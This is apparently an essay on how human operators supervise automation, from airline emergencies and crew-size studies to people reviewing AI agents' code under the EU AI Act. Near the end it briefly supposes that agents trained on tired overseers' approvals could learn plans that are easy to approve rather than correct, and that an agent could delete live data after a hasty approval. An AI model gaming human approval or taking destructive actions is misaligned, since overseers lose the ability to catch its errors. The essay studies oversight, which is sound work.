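The rescued flights differed from the crashes in more than the time available. A crew needs enough time for its particular problem, and it needs less when the failure is clear or there is a safe way around it. Sullenberger had less time than either 737 MAX crew, but he knew within seconds what had happened, because losing both engines is hard to mistake for anything else, and he landed successfully. The 737 MAX crews had no such clear sign of what was wrong. The Qantas 32 crew had complicated damage but almost two hours to assess it. The Qantas 72 crew found instruments that let them fly without diagnosing their fault.

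The pilots' experience showed in specific actions. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit early and chose a flap setting that the guidance did not specify. The captains of Qantas 72 and Lion Air 043 both compared the displays on the two sides of the cockpit. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. This fits the idea that experience helps, though test pilots also have different training and may be more used to expecting trouble.

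Five accidents cannot show how much experience mattered. All three successful crews flew Airbuses, while both crashes involved the same Boeing software. Chandra and colleagues point out that the successful crews were probably also native English speakers, which may have made alerts and manuals easier to understand. They call their observations "somewhat speculative". Total flying hours are also a crude measure of what a pilot will notice. It was the FedEx first officer who saw the other aircraft, although he had only 465 hours on the 767 and his captain had 1,324.

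Extra pilots helped most when there was time to divide the work. Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit, with more than 70,000 flying hours between them, because a senior captain was assessing the captain and another was assessing the assessor. Some could investigate the damage while others flew, but having five pilots was a scheduling coincidence that no airline could rely on. At Austin, a third FedEx pilot was travelling in the spare seat, but the NTSB did not describe him taking part in the go-around.

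Working controls may have mattered more than any quality of the crew. After the initial emergency, all four aircraft responded to their pilots, whereas on the 737 MAX the stabilizer kept moving against the pilots' inputs. In 1989 a disc burst in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232. An engine disc later burst on Qantas 32 too, but on the United flight the fragments disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. With help from an instructor who was aboard as a passenger, the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. Despite their extraordinary flying, the aircraft broke up on landing, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

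Luck also helped. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*, notes that the NTSB used the word "fortuitous" about the Hudson landing. The aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, although its route did not require it. AVweb's *NTSB Releases “Miracle” Report* lists good visibility, calm winds and nearby rescuers among the reasons everyone survived. On Qantas 32, investigators found signs that a brief fire inside the damaged wing tank had gone out by itself. At Austin, slightly thicker fog could have hidden the 737 until it was too late to climb.

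### Cases chosen for their endings

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, an FAA-sponsored study, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) say openly that they selected 14 accidents in which the pilots had "saved the day", including both Qantas flights and United 232. A sample chosen this way will show capable pilots. The study found that crews recognised when a procedure did not fit and worked out new solutions by trial and error. It also listed good communication, persistence, calmness and a military background as contributors to safe outcomes.

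A collection of successes can show what rescuing an aircraft involves, but it can't show that calm, persistence and improvisation caused the good outcomes. Pilots on flights that crashed may have been calm and persistent too. Improvising can also make an emergency worse, and a study of successes will include few cases where it did.

One of the 14 shows how misleading the label can be, because the crew had helped to create the emergency from which they rescued the aircraft. In 2001 the crew of Air Transat flight 236 noticed a fuel imbalance over the Atlantic and fed fuel from the full side of their A330 to a leaking engine, the kind of mistake that the Qantas 32 crew later avoided. Both engines eventually stopped, and the pilots glided to a runway in the Azores, saving all 306 people aboard.

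Comparing similar emergencies that ended differently is a better test, and Sarter and colleagues also compared five accidents in which both engines stopped. One was TransAsia flight 235, a turboprop that lost power in one engine shortly after leaving Taipei in 2015. The crew shut down the working engine, and 43 of the 58 people aboard died. Compared with the Hudson landing, this accident shows that a crew with little time at low altitude can also turn a manageable failure into a fatal one.

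The Volpe study partly addresses the selection problem by including ordinary malfunctions. Chandra and colleagues searched a US database of voluntary safety reports, set aside the shortest ones, and read the others in random order until they had 20 cases in which a fault could have affected control of the aircraft. In about half, the crew struggled to work out what was wrong. Nearly all the crews failed to fix the fault in flight, and most turned back or diverted. These cases are less dramatic than the Hudson landing and probably more typical of successful responses. The sample is still selective, though, because it includes only emergencies that pilots survived and could report.

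Pilots' unions have an interest in how people interpret these cases, because some manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. The US Air Line Pilots Association cited Austin as evidence against such a reduction. On the day the NTSB adopted its findings, the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, said in a statement published by Aero Crew News that the findings showed the importance of "two highly trained, well-rested pilots".

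The union has a point about the second pilot, because the captain saw only fog and relied on the first officer's call. The union's phrase "well-rested" is harder to support, because the first officer said he had napped for three hours the previous afternoon and then slept for about three and a half hours before getting up at 00:50 for the flight. It is also unclear from the Austin incident whether having a second pilot is safer than having one pilot with a reliable warning of traffic on the runway, because neither aircraft had such a warning. The case for two pilots depends on evidence about crew size from many more flights, including those on which the second pilot missed the danger or added to it.

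## How often operators fail and how often they rescue

Safety boards choose most of their cases by outcome, so their investigations of wrecks and rescues can't show how often operators fail. Measuring that requires counting across many flights. Two groups have tried this for airline pilots, and their results seem to contradict each other. An ICAO working group found signs of automation dependency in more than a third of the accidents it examined. NASA researchers calculated that pilots step in to keep flights safe about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes.

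### Signs of dependency in 28 of 77 accidents

The ICAO group's 2023 review drew on 386 reports. In 28 of 77 accidents (36%), it found signs that crews had relied on automation without adequately checking it. The share was 22% (eight of 36) for accidents before 2010 and 49% (20 of 41) for later ones.

Reviewers who code accidents in this way rely on the investigators' account of what the crew did. They can code a crew's failure to correct a falling speed if the investigators timed it, but the same behaviour won't appear in the report if the investigators never asked how the crew was monitoring. The group found that dependency is under-reported, so 36% may be too low even for these accidents. Hindsight tends to raise the figure, because almost any unchecked reading looks like dependency once people know the reading was false.

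The rise after 2010 is harder to interpret. If the underlying share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in fifty. But boards may have become better at looking for dependency. If the earlier reports left out the signs in just six accidents, the true share before 2010 would be 39%, and most of the increase would disappear. The group could not say what caused the rise.

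A share of accidents also differs from a rate per flight. If better equipment had prevented half of the 28 early accidents without signs of dependency, the share with such signs would have risen from 22% to 36% without any change in how crews behaved. To find out whether pilots have become more dependent, researchers would need to know how often crews fail to check the automation on flights that end normally.

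The 77 accidents all concerned the aircraft's flight path, where dependency is most likely to matter. The sample leaves out accidents such as a collapsed landing gear or a fire at the gate, so the 36% figure doesn't apply to all airline accidents. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick in the trade magazine Aviation Week, reported that the group had found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. The headline's claim that dependence "is growing" is stronger than the evidence supports.

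### NASA's search for what goes right

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, argue that aviation collects large amounts of data on failures and very little on the work that keeps ordinary flights safe. They compare this gap to one that Abraham Wald noticed when he advised the Allies during the Second World War on where to add armour to aircraft. The military had mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that returned and planned to protect the places with the most holes. Wald reasoned that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour.

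The gap affects decisions about automation. Uber, then planning an air taxi service, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatal crashes and concluded that it was safest to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues object that this assumes people only make flying less safe. An estimate of how safe an aircraft would be without a pilot has to include the accidents that pilots now prevent, which nobody had measured.

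The NASA team looked for evidence of them in interviews, surveys and flight data. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019), a set of slides on the same project, reports that 92% of the control tower staff surveyed said they showed resilience at work at least once a day, meaning that they adjusted to changes and disturbances so that operations could continue. Three-quarters said they made traffic decisions at least once a week that their written procedures did not specify. These figures are self-reported, and few people would say they never adapt.

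The flight data are more informative. The team took 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, and trained an algorithm to recognise patterns that tended to precede the excess speed. The researchers then looked for flights that showed the same patterns but did not end up too fast. On one, the pilot had reset the selected speed, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent.

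This comes closer to counting rescues than a tally of malfunctions does, because it starts with flights that were heading for trouble. But being too fast at 1,000 feet is still a long way from an accident, and a flight recorder can't show why a pilot acted. Holbrook and colleagues had the same difficulty with an earlier analysis of more than ten million arrivals at 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% of flights fully followed the published route and heights. Pilots may have been steering around storms, or the procedures may not have suited the traffic. The figure shows that flights usually deviate from the published procedures, but not that deviating made them safer.

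### Where 157,000 comes from

Holbrook's slides introduced the best-known calculation as a "thought experiment". It starts with Boeing's figures for jets worldwide between 2007 and 2016, when there were 388 accidents in 244 million departures, or one for about every 629,000 flights. A US government and industry working group reported in 2013 that pilots had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. An older study implicated human error in 70% to 80% of civil and military accidents, and Holbrook used the higher figure.

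For each accident there were therefore about 126,000 flights on which pilots managed a malfunction. Human error contributed to only 0.8 of an accident, so the last step is to divide by 0.8:

629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

The slides put the totals behind this ratio at about 48.8 million flights with a managed malfunction and 310 accidents involving human error. NASA's team published the ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the US pilots' union ALPA, to support the statement that "pilots cause safety every day." The article attributes the 20% to Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers watch crews at work.

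The ratio of 157,000 is a quarter of the number of flights per accident, since it is that number multiplied by 0.20 and divided by 0.80. If better engines halved the accident rate and the two percentages stayed the same, the ratio would double to 314,000, although pilots had done nothing new. A lower estimate of human error also raises the ratio. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues cite accident statistics in which the flight crew was a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. With 60% in place of 80%, the ratio becomes 210,000.

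The more serious problem is that the ratio compares accidents with malfunctions of every degree of seriousness, most of which would not have caused an accident. If managing a malfunction had prevented an accident every time, then without pilots one flight in five would have crashed, or more than 13,000 a day. It would be fairer to compare the malfunctions crews managed with all the errors they made, including the many that had no consequences, or to compare accidents prevented with accidents caused, but nobody has counted the accidents prevented.

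The calculation can still be used to find a break-even point, which the NASA article doesn't mention. If more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the pilots' intervention, pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. At a rate of one in 10,000, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents in the ten years, compared with the 310 that human error contributed to; at one in a million, they would have prevented only 49. One in 157,000 is a low threshold, and pilots seem likely to exceed it. The count also leaves out storms, traffic conflicts and controllers' mistakes, which pilots manage as well.

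But "otherwise" depends on what would replace the pilot. An airliner built for two pilots would crash on practically every flight with nobody aboard to fly it. An aircraft designed to fly itself would automatically handle many malfunctions that now need a person, but it would also have new malfunctions of its own. The break-even calculation can show that removing pilots from existing aircraft would be disastrous, which nobody disputes, but not how an aircraft designed to fly without them would perform.

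Pilots' unions have used the figure in the debate over smaller crews. *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, from the British pilots' union BALPA, attributes it to a NASA study and calls reduced crews "a backwards step". BALPA is right that the figure covers only malfunctions and so leaves out much of what pilots do. But crews of at least two handled those malfunctions, so the figure doesn't show how many a single pilot would have managed.

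### A hydraulic leak with one pilot or two

NASA and the FAA studied that question in an experiment. Kramer and colleagues explained that they did so because people generally accept that a well-trained pilot is central to safety, but there were few or no data on how many accidents crews avert.

The researchers recruited 36 airline pilots, in 18 crews from five airlines, all current on the Boeing 737-800. The pilots flew a full-motion 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, with a live air traffic controller on the radio, storms along the mountains and their own airlines' checklists. Over two days they faced six kinds of failure. Some flights had two pilots throughout. On "reduced crew" flights, one pilot was resting when the failure happened and returned two minutes after the other pilot learned of it. On single-pilot flights, the pilot handled the failure alone.

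One of the failures was a large leak in one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems, about five minutes before the descent. Warning lights came on and, if the autopilot connected to that system was in use, it disconnected with an alarm. The failure was more inconvenient than dangerous, because a second hydraulic system could fully power all the flight controls and a second autopilot was available. The crew still had to find the right checklist, shut down the pumps and lower the landing gear by hand.

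All 18 of these flights, six with each arrangement, landed safely. Full two-pilot crews started the right checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 minutes for the other two arrangements. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the delay on reduced crew flights was built into the experiment, which kept one pilot away for two minutes. Only one of the six pilots left at the controls started the checklist before the other pilot returned, and after subtracting those two minutes the average was similar to that of a full crew. Single pilots were slow because the failure had disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly while looking for the handbook.

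Once pilots had begun the checklist, crew size did not significantly affect how long it took. But on one reduced crew flight, the first officer did not show the returning captain where to start, and they left out two items, including switching off the hydraulic pumps. On a real aircraft, a pump could have burned out or caught fire. Another pilot, flying alone, forgot to move the landing gear lever and set off a ground proximity warning during the landing.

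Two of the six pilots who flew alone lost track of what their aircraft was doing. One asked for time in a holding pattern and meant to hold his height, but selected a different mode. The aircraft descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he realised. The other worked through the checklist while neither he nor the autopilot was flying the aircraft. It was well trimmed and began to descend when the automatic throttle reduced power. It lost 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he engaged the working autopilot. He was cleared to descend, so he broke no rule, but he had not expected the descent. Kramer and colleagues found no comparable loss of awareness on the flights with two pilots.

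These cases support the idea that a second pilot helps most by watching the aircraft while the first deals with the fault, but they don't establish a failure rate. Six safe landings by single pilots are statistically compatible with any failure rate from zero to nearly 40%. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment about failures, and the simulated aircraft was designed for two people. A cockpit designed for one might put the checklist on a screen and keep the autopilot working after a leak.

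Another of the six failures was a loss of reliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the emergency on Air France 447. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crews responded. *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017), which sums up the whole experiment, reports that crews of every size overcame the failures. But workload was significantly higher for single pilots, and pilots rated safety and performance lower when flying alone. On normal flights, workload ratings were almost as high for two pilots as for one, so the second pilot mattered most when something went wrong.

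Pilots can survive an airspeed failure in a simulator without handling it well. In a later NASA paper, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues noted that unreliable airspeed had contributed to many accidents in which crews lost control of the aircraft. Highly skilled pilots still had trouble with it, even though airlines and the FAA had developed training and checklists.

### Flying with fewer pilots

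Most large aircraft manufacturers and makers of cockpit systems are working on aircraft for one pilot, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*, an article in a Cambridge University Press journal. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on how to assess the risks of two proposals. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone.

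EASA reported in 2025 that the research had not sufficiently shown that, with current cockpit designs, extended minimum-crew flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit. The unresolved problems included fatigue, grogginess after waking, detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated, and the loss of a second person to check for errors. EASA did not conclude that the flights would be more dangerous, but regulators normally expect whoever proposes a change to prove that it is as safe, so the lack of proof is enough to stop it.

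The NASA experiment is consistent with EASA's concern about waking pilots. Its resting captain sat in the left seat, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and came back after exactly two minutes. A pilot asleep in a bunk would need time to wake, return to the cockpit and learn what had happened. Bainbridge's process operators had allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes for that last step. If the crew has less time than that to deal with a fault, the rested pilot may return too late to help, as the captain of Air France 447 did.

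In their study for the FAA, Sarter and colleagues list what a second pilot contributes: sharing the workload, watching the instruments and the surroundings, handling emergencies and taking over if the other pilot is incapacitated. They also say the industry needs more experimental data on reduced-crew and single-pilot flying. The second pilot's value on ordinary flights is especially hard to measure, because flight recorder data won't show a rescue if a pilot points out a wrong setting before it has any effect.

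### An accounting

The two kinds of case in accident files belong in one sum. For a given number of trips:

accident rate = automation failures × chance that the operator does not recover + accidents that the operator introduces

"Automation failures" here has to include situations the automation was never designed to handle, as well as broken parts. The first term covers failures where the crew could not step in; failures the crew recovered from are not counted in the total. The second term covers accidents that happen because a person was in charge, such as when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground on approach.

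The ICAO and NASA figures each give only part of what is needed to compare failures with rescues. ICAO's reviewers studied accidents, so they missed every failure that crews recovered from and saw only some of the rest. NASA's estimate counts malfunctions that crews managed but does not separate the dangerous ones from the trivial. Dividing one figure by the other would not help, because they count different things on different flights.

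Even without real values, the formula shows why better automation can reduce accidents less than its makers expect. Suppose automation fails 100 times in a given number of trips and operators recover 90% of the time, so there are ten accidents. Engineers then make failures ten times rarer, but the operators, who now have less practice and less reason to watch closely, recover only half the time. The same number of trips now leads to ten failures and five accidents, so accidents have only halved.

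| | Failures | Operators recover | Accidents from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original automation | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Ten times fewer failures, same recovery | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Ten times fewer failures, worse recovery | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Original automation, very capable operators | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Ten times fewer failures, worse recovery | 10 | 80% | 2 |

In the first example the improvement is still worth having. If operators recover from 90% of failures to begin with, making failures ten times rarer can't increase the number of accidents, even if the operators stop recovering altogether. The last two rows are more worrying. Operators who recover 99% of the time have one accident per 100 failures, and if their recovery rate then drops to 80%, accidents double even though failures are ten times rarer. The higher the recovery rate was to begin with, the more accidents can increase when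 it falls. Airline crews recover from nearly all malfunctions, so they may be closer to the last two rows than to the first three, although many of their malfunctions would have been harmless anyway.

The second term usually has the opposite effect. An autopilot that holds the right height for hours removes thousands of chances for pilot error, and this could outweigh a considerable drop in how often pilots recover from failures. Automation can also introduce new kinds of error. The crew of Asiana 214 misunderstood what was controlling their speed, although no part of the aircraft had failed. Whether their accident belongs in the first term or the second depends on whether an autothrottle that stops holding speed, as designed, counts as a failure. To keep the count honest, an analyst would have to settle such cases in advance rather than assign them to whichever term suited the argument.

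### Whether recovery really drops

The fall from 90% to 50% is invented, and the argument depends on whether something like it happens. The best general evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014), which combined the results of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage of a task or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

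As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better while the automation worked, and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The losses were most likely when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. A map display that marks a ship's position leaves the officer to decide where to steer, whereas a system that selects the new course leaves the officer only to approve or monitor it. This agrees with the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which participants lost understanding when the program took over their decisions. It also suggests that designers might stop short of automating decisions if people have to remain the fallback, but Onnasch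 and colleagues saw a direct trade-off. Limiting automation so that people can recover from its failures gives up some of its benefit on every ordinary trip.

The meta-analysis supports the direction of the change in the example, but not its size. It summarised effects by their statistical significance, so it doesn't show whether recovery falls from 90% to 50% or only to 88%. It is also about how much of the task a machine does, while the example is about how rarely the machine fails. The two often go together, but an engineer can make an autopilot more reliable without giving it new tasks. There is less evidence on reliability alone, and the small complacency experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues found no clear effect.

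Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later questioned whether the effect applies to professionals at all. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) studied licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. Unlike most participants in laboratory studies, professionals have years of experience and work in teams, and either could keep recovery high. The accidents show only that these protections sometimes fail.

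Experiments with professional crews could narrow the uncertainty, but they would have to be much larger. A crew can be surprised by a particular failure only once, so each crew gives only one useful result. Researchers would need about 100 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the recovery rate from 99% to 90%, which would mean ten times as many accidents per failure. The NASA and FAA experiment had six crews for the hydraulic leak.

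## People who supervise AI software

Lawmakers and researchers are now applying lessons from cockpits and control rooms to people who supervise AI outside vehicles. A recruiter may check a program's ranking of job applicants. A programmer may approve code from an AI agent, software that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Each is the fallback if the software makes a mistake.

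### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. The law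 allows exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

Article 14 also names automation bias, which the NTSB suspected on the Royal Majesty, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. But awareness is a weak safeguard. Participants in the 1992 complacency experiment missed faults despite a warning, and a 2010 review cited by Gan and Gan found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how hard the duty will be to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider might satisfy the duty with an on-screen warning, even if the customer then gives its staff hundreds of decisions an hour.

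The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Together the two articles cover information, skill and authority. Neither mentions how long an overseer should have to decide, although "support" could include enough time. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work.

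None of this applies yet. An amending law postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Uber's test programme would have passed many checklists because it had a trained operator, a working override and a rule against phones.

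### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan ask what happens to human skill when an automated checker takes over most of the checking. They measure how well people and tools together separate faulty work from sound work with an index called d′ (d-prime). It is the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, after converting both to scores on a normal curve. In their model, the square of d′ is a sum:

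d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

Each addition helps less than the one before. If staff have little skill and one false alarm in 20 is acceptable, then by this formula one more unit of skill raises detection from about 53% to 64% with the weakest of the paper's three simulated checkers, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore pay for less practice as its checker improves.

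| Simulated checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker is still worth having, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one using the weakest. Most of the danger comes at the start of a failure, when a promise to retrain staff doesn't help. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum.

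These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose, so they show that the effect is possible but don't measure its size. The closest real evidence they found is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without the AI detected adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

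### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue a goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its results and foreseeing possible harm. The agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so people start to approve out of habit. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise a bad plan.

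Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk, one that an ordinary autopilot does not pose. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right.

This is a position paper with no new data. It takes its general pattern from Bainbridge and research on older automation, and applies it to AI agents by analogy. It has some direct evidence about agents, including research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis, which the paper labels "potential".

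Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show whether people get better at it with experience.

### A programmer reviewing an agent's changes

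Programmers often submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague can review before merging it into the main program. AI agents now submit pull requests too. Article 14 would probably not cover most of this work, because programming is not among the high-risk fields named in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But researchers have measured parts of this work, so the four questions have at least partial answers.

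A reviewer can read every changed line, but it is harder to know why the agent made a change and whether it works. The agent may supply an explanation and tests, but if it misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had this weakness when it checked one dead-reckoned position against another. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed revisions. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and a label attributing the code to a person or an AI had no clear effect.

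Code reviewers say they are wary of AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

People who review AI agents' code may become less cautious with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same period. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed flat, so easier work is not an obvious explanation. This looks like complacency, but some reviewers may have learned which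 changes were safe, and approval rates don't measure how many errors got through.

Reviewers rarely have to decide within seconds and can usually leave a doubtful change unmerged overnight, but the number of changes waiting limits the time they can give each one. In the same study, the delay before a review rose about 3.5-fold while comments declined, which suggests that changes waited longer without getting a closer look. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that there was more to correct.

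Often there is no record that a person reviewed an agent's changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined projects that received pull requests from both people and agents. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but automated agents did all the reviewing in 58% of those. Therefore, about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person, although people may read a change without commenting.

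Starting from an AI-written review can narrow a human reviewer's attention. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers in which those who had such a review concentrated on the places it flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. Automated review may not save time either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of automated review across 4,335 pull requests, in which the average time to close a pull request increased.

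The best experiment on skill is a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 mostly junior engineers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and then take a quiz. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, reports that engineers with AI help averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which are closest to a reviewer's job. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

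Among the engineers who had AI, those who used it for conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). The engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may have been stronger already. The Decoder notes that the trial covered a one-hour task with a chatbot, not an agent. The trial also measured skills that people failed to gain rather than skills that experienced programmers lost, so it is better evidence for Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators than for her point about experts getting out of practice.

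Authority is the reviewer's strongest point. A reviewer with the power to block a merge can refuse a change, and no automation reverses that decision the way an autothrottle can move a pilot's levers back. Managers can weaken this authority by rewarding volume, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Responsibility may also be unclear. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. A refusal also protects software only if it comes before the change takes effect. If an agent working directly on a live system deletes data after a hasty approval, it is too late to press a stop button.

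### Where the comparison with pilots fails

A programmer generally needs no licence to approve an agent's code, and no regulator requires reviewers to show in regular simulator sessions that they can still find a fault unaided. Reviewers also handle more unrelated work than pilots do, since they may have changes from several agents open alongside other tasks. The complacency experiments involved competing tasks, so their findings may apply better to code review than to a quiet cruise flight.

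The research on surprise is less relevant, because a confused reviewer can usually stop, run the program and ask a colleague. The pilots of flight 447 had to keep flying while they worked out what was wrong.

An organisation can also test its software reviewers in a way that would be unthinkable on a passenger flight, by planting known errors among the changes awaiting review and counting how many the reviewers catch. It needs safeguards to keep these errors out of the finished program. Both papers from 2026 recommend such tests. Having a reviewer judge 100 faulty changes and 100 sound ones is enough for a rough estimate of d′, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

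Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work 40 supervised hours before resuming the role if they have worked too few shifts. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without automated help, take regular unaided tests, and return under supervision if they fell short. Neither paper tests whether such rules would keep software reviewers competent.

### Who investigates when AI fails

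AI has no permanent equivalent of a safety board. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an early example of an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The provider must then investigate its own system, assess the risk and take corrective action, in cooperation with the authorities. The NTSB, by contrast, excludes the manufacturer from the analysis.

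The purpose of reporting also differs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability for providers among the aims of reporting. Accountability is reasonable, but a company that expects a penalty has a reason to disclose as little as possible. An NTSB-style inquiry into a harmful software change would examine not only the programmer who approved it but also the length of the review queue, the quality of the tests and the decision to have one reviewer instead of two.

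Any outside investigator would need evidence, and the Act requires some of it to be preserved. A provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a fault that harms people slowly. The BEA could still read flight 447's recorders almost two years after the crash, but if a hiring system's bias went unnoticed for that long, the employer might already have deleted the logs.
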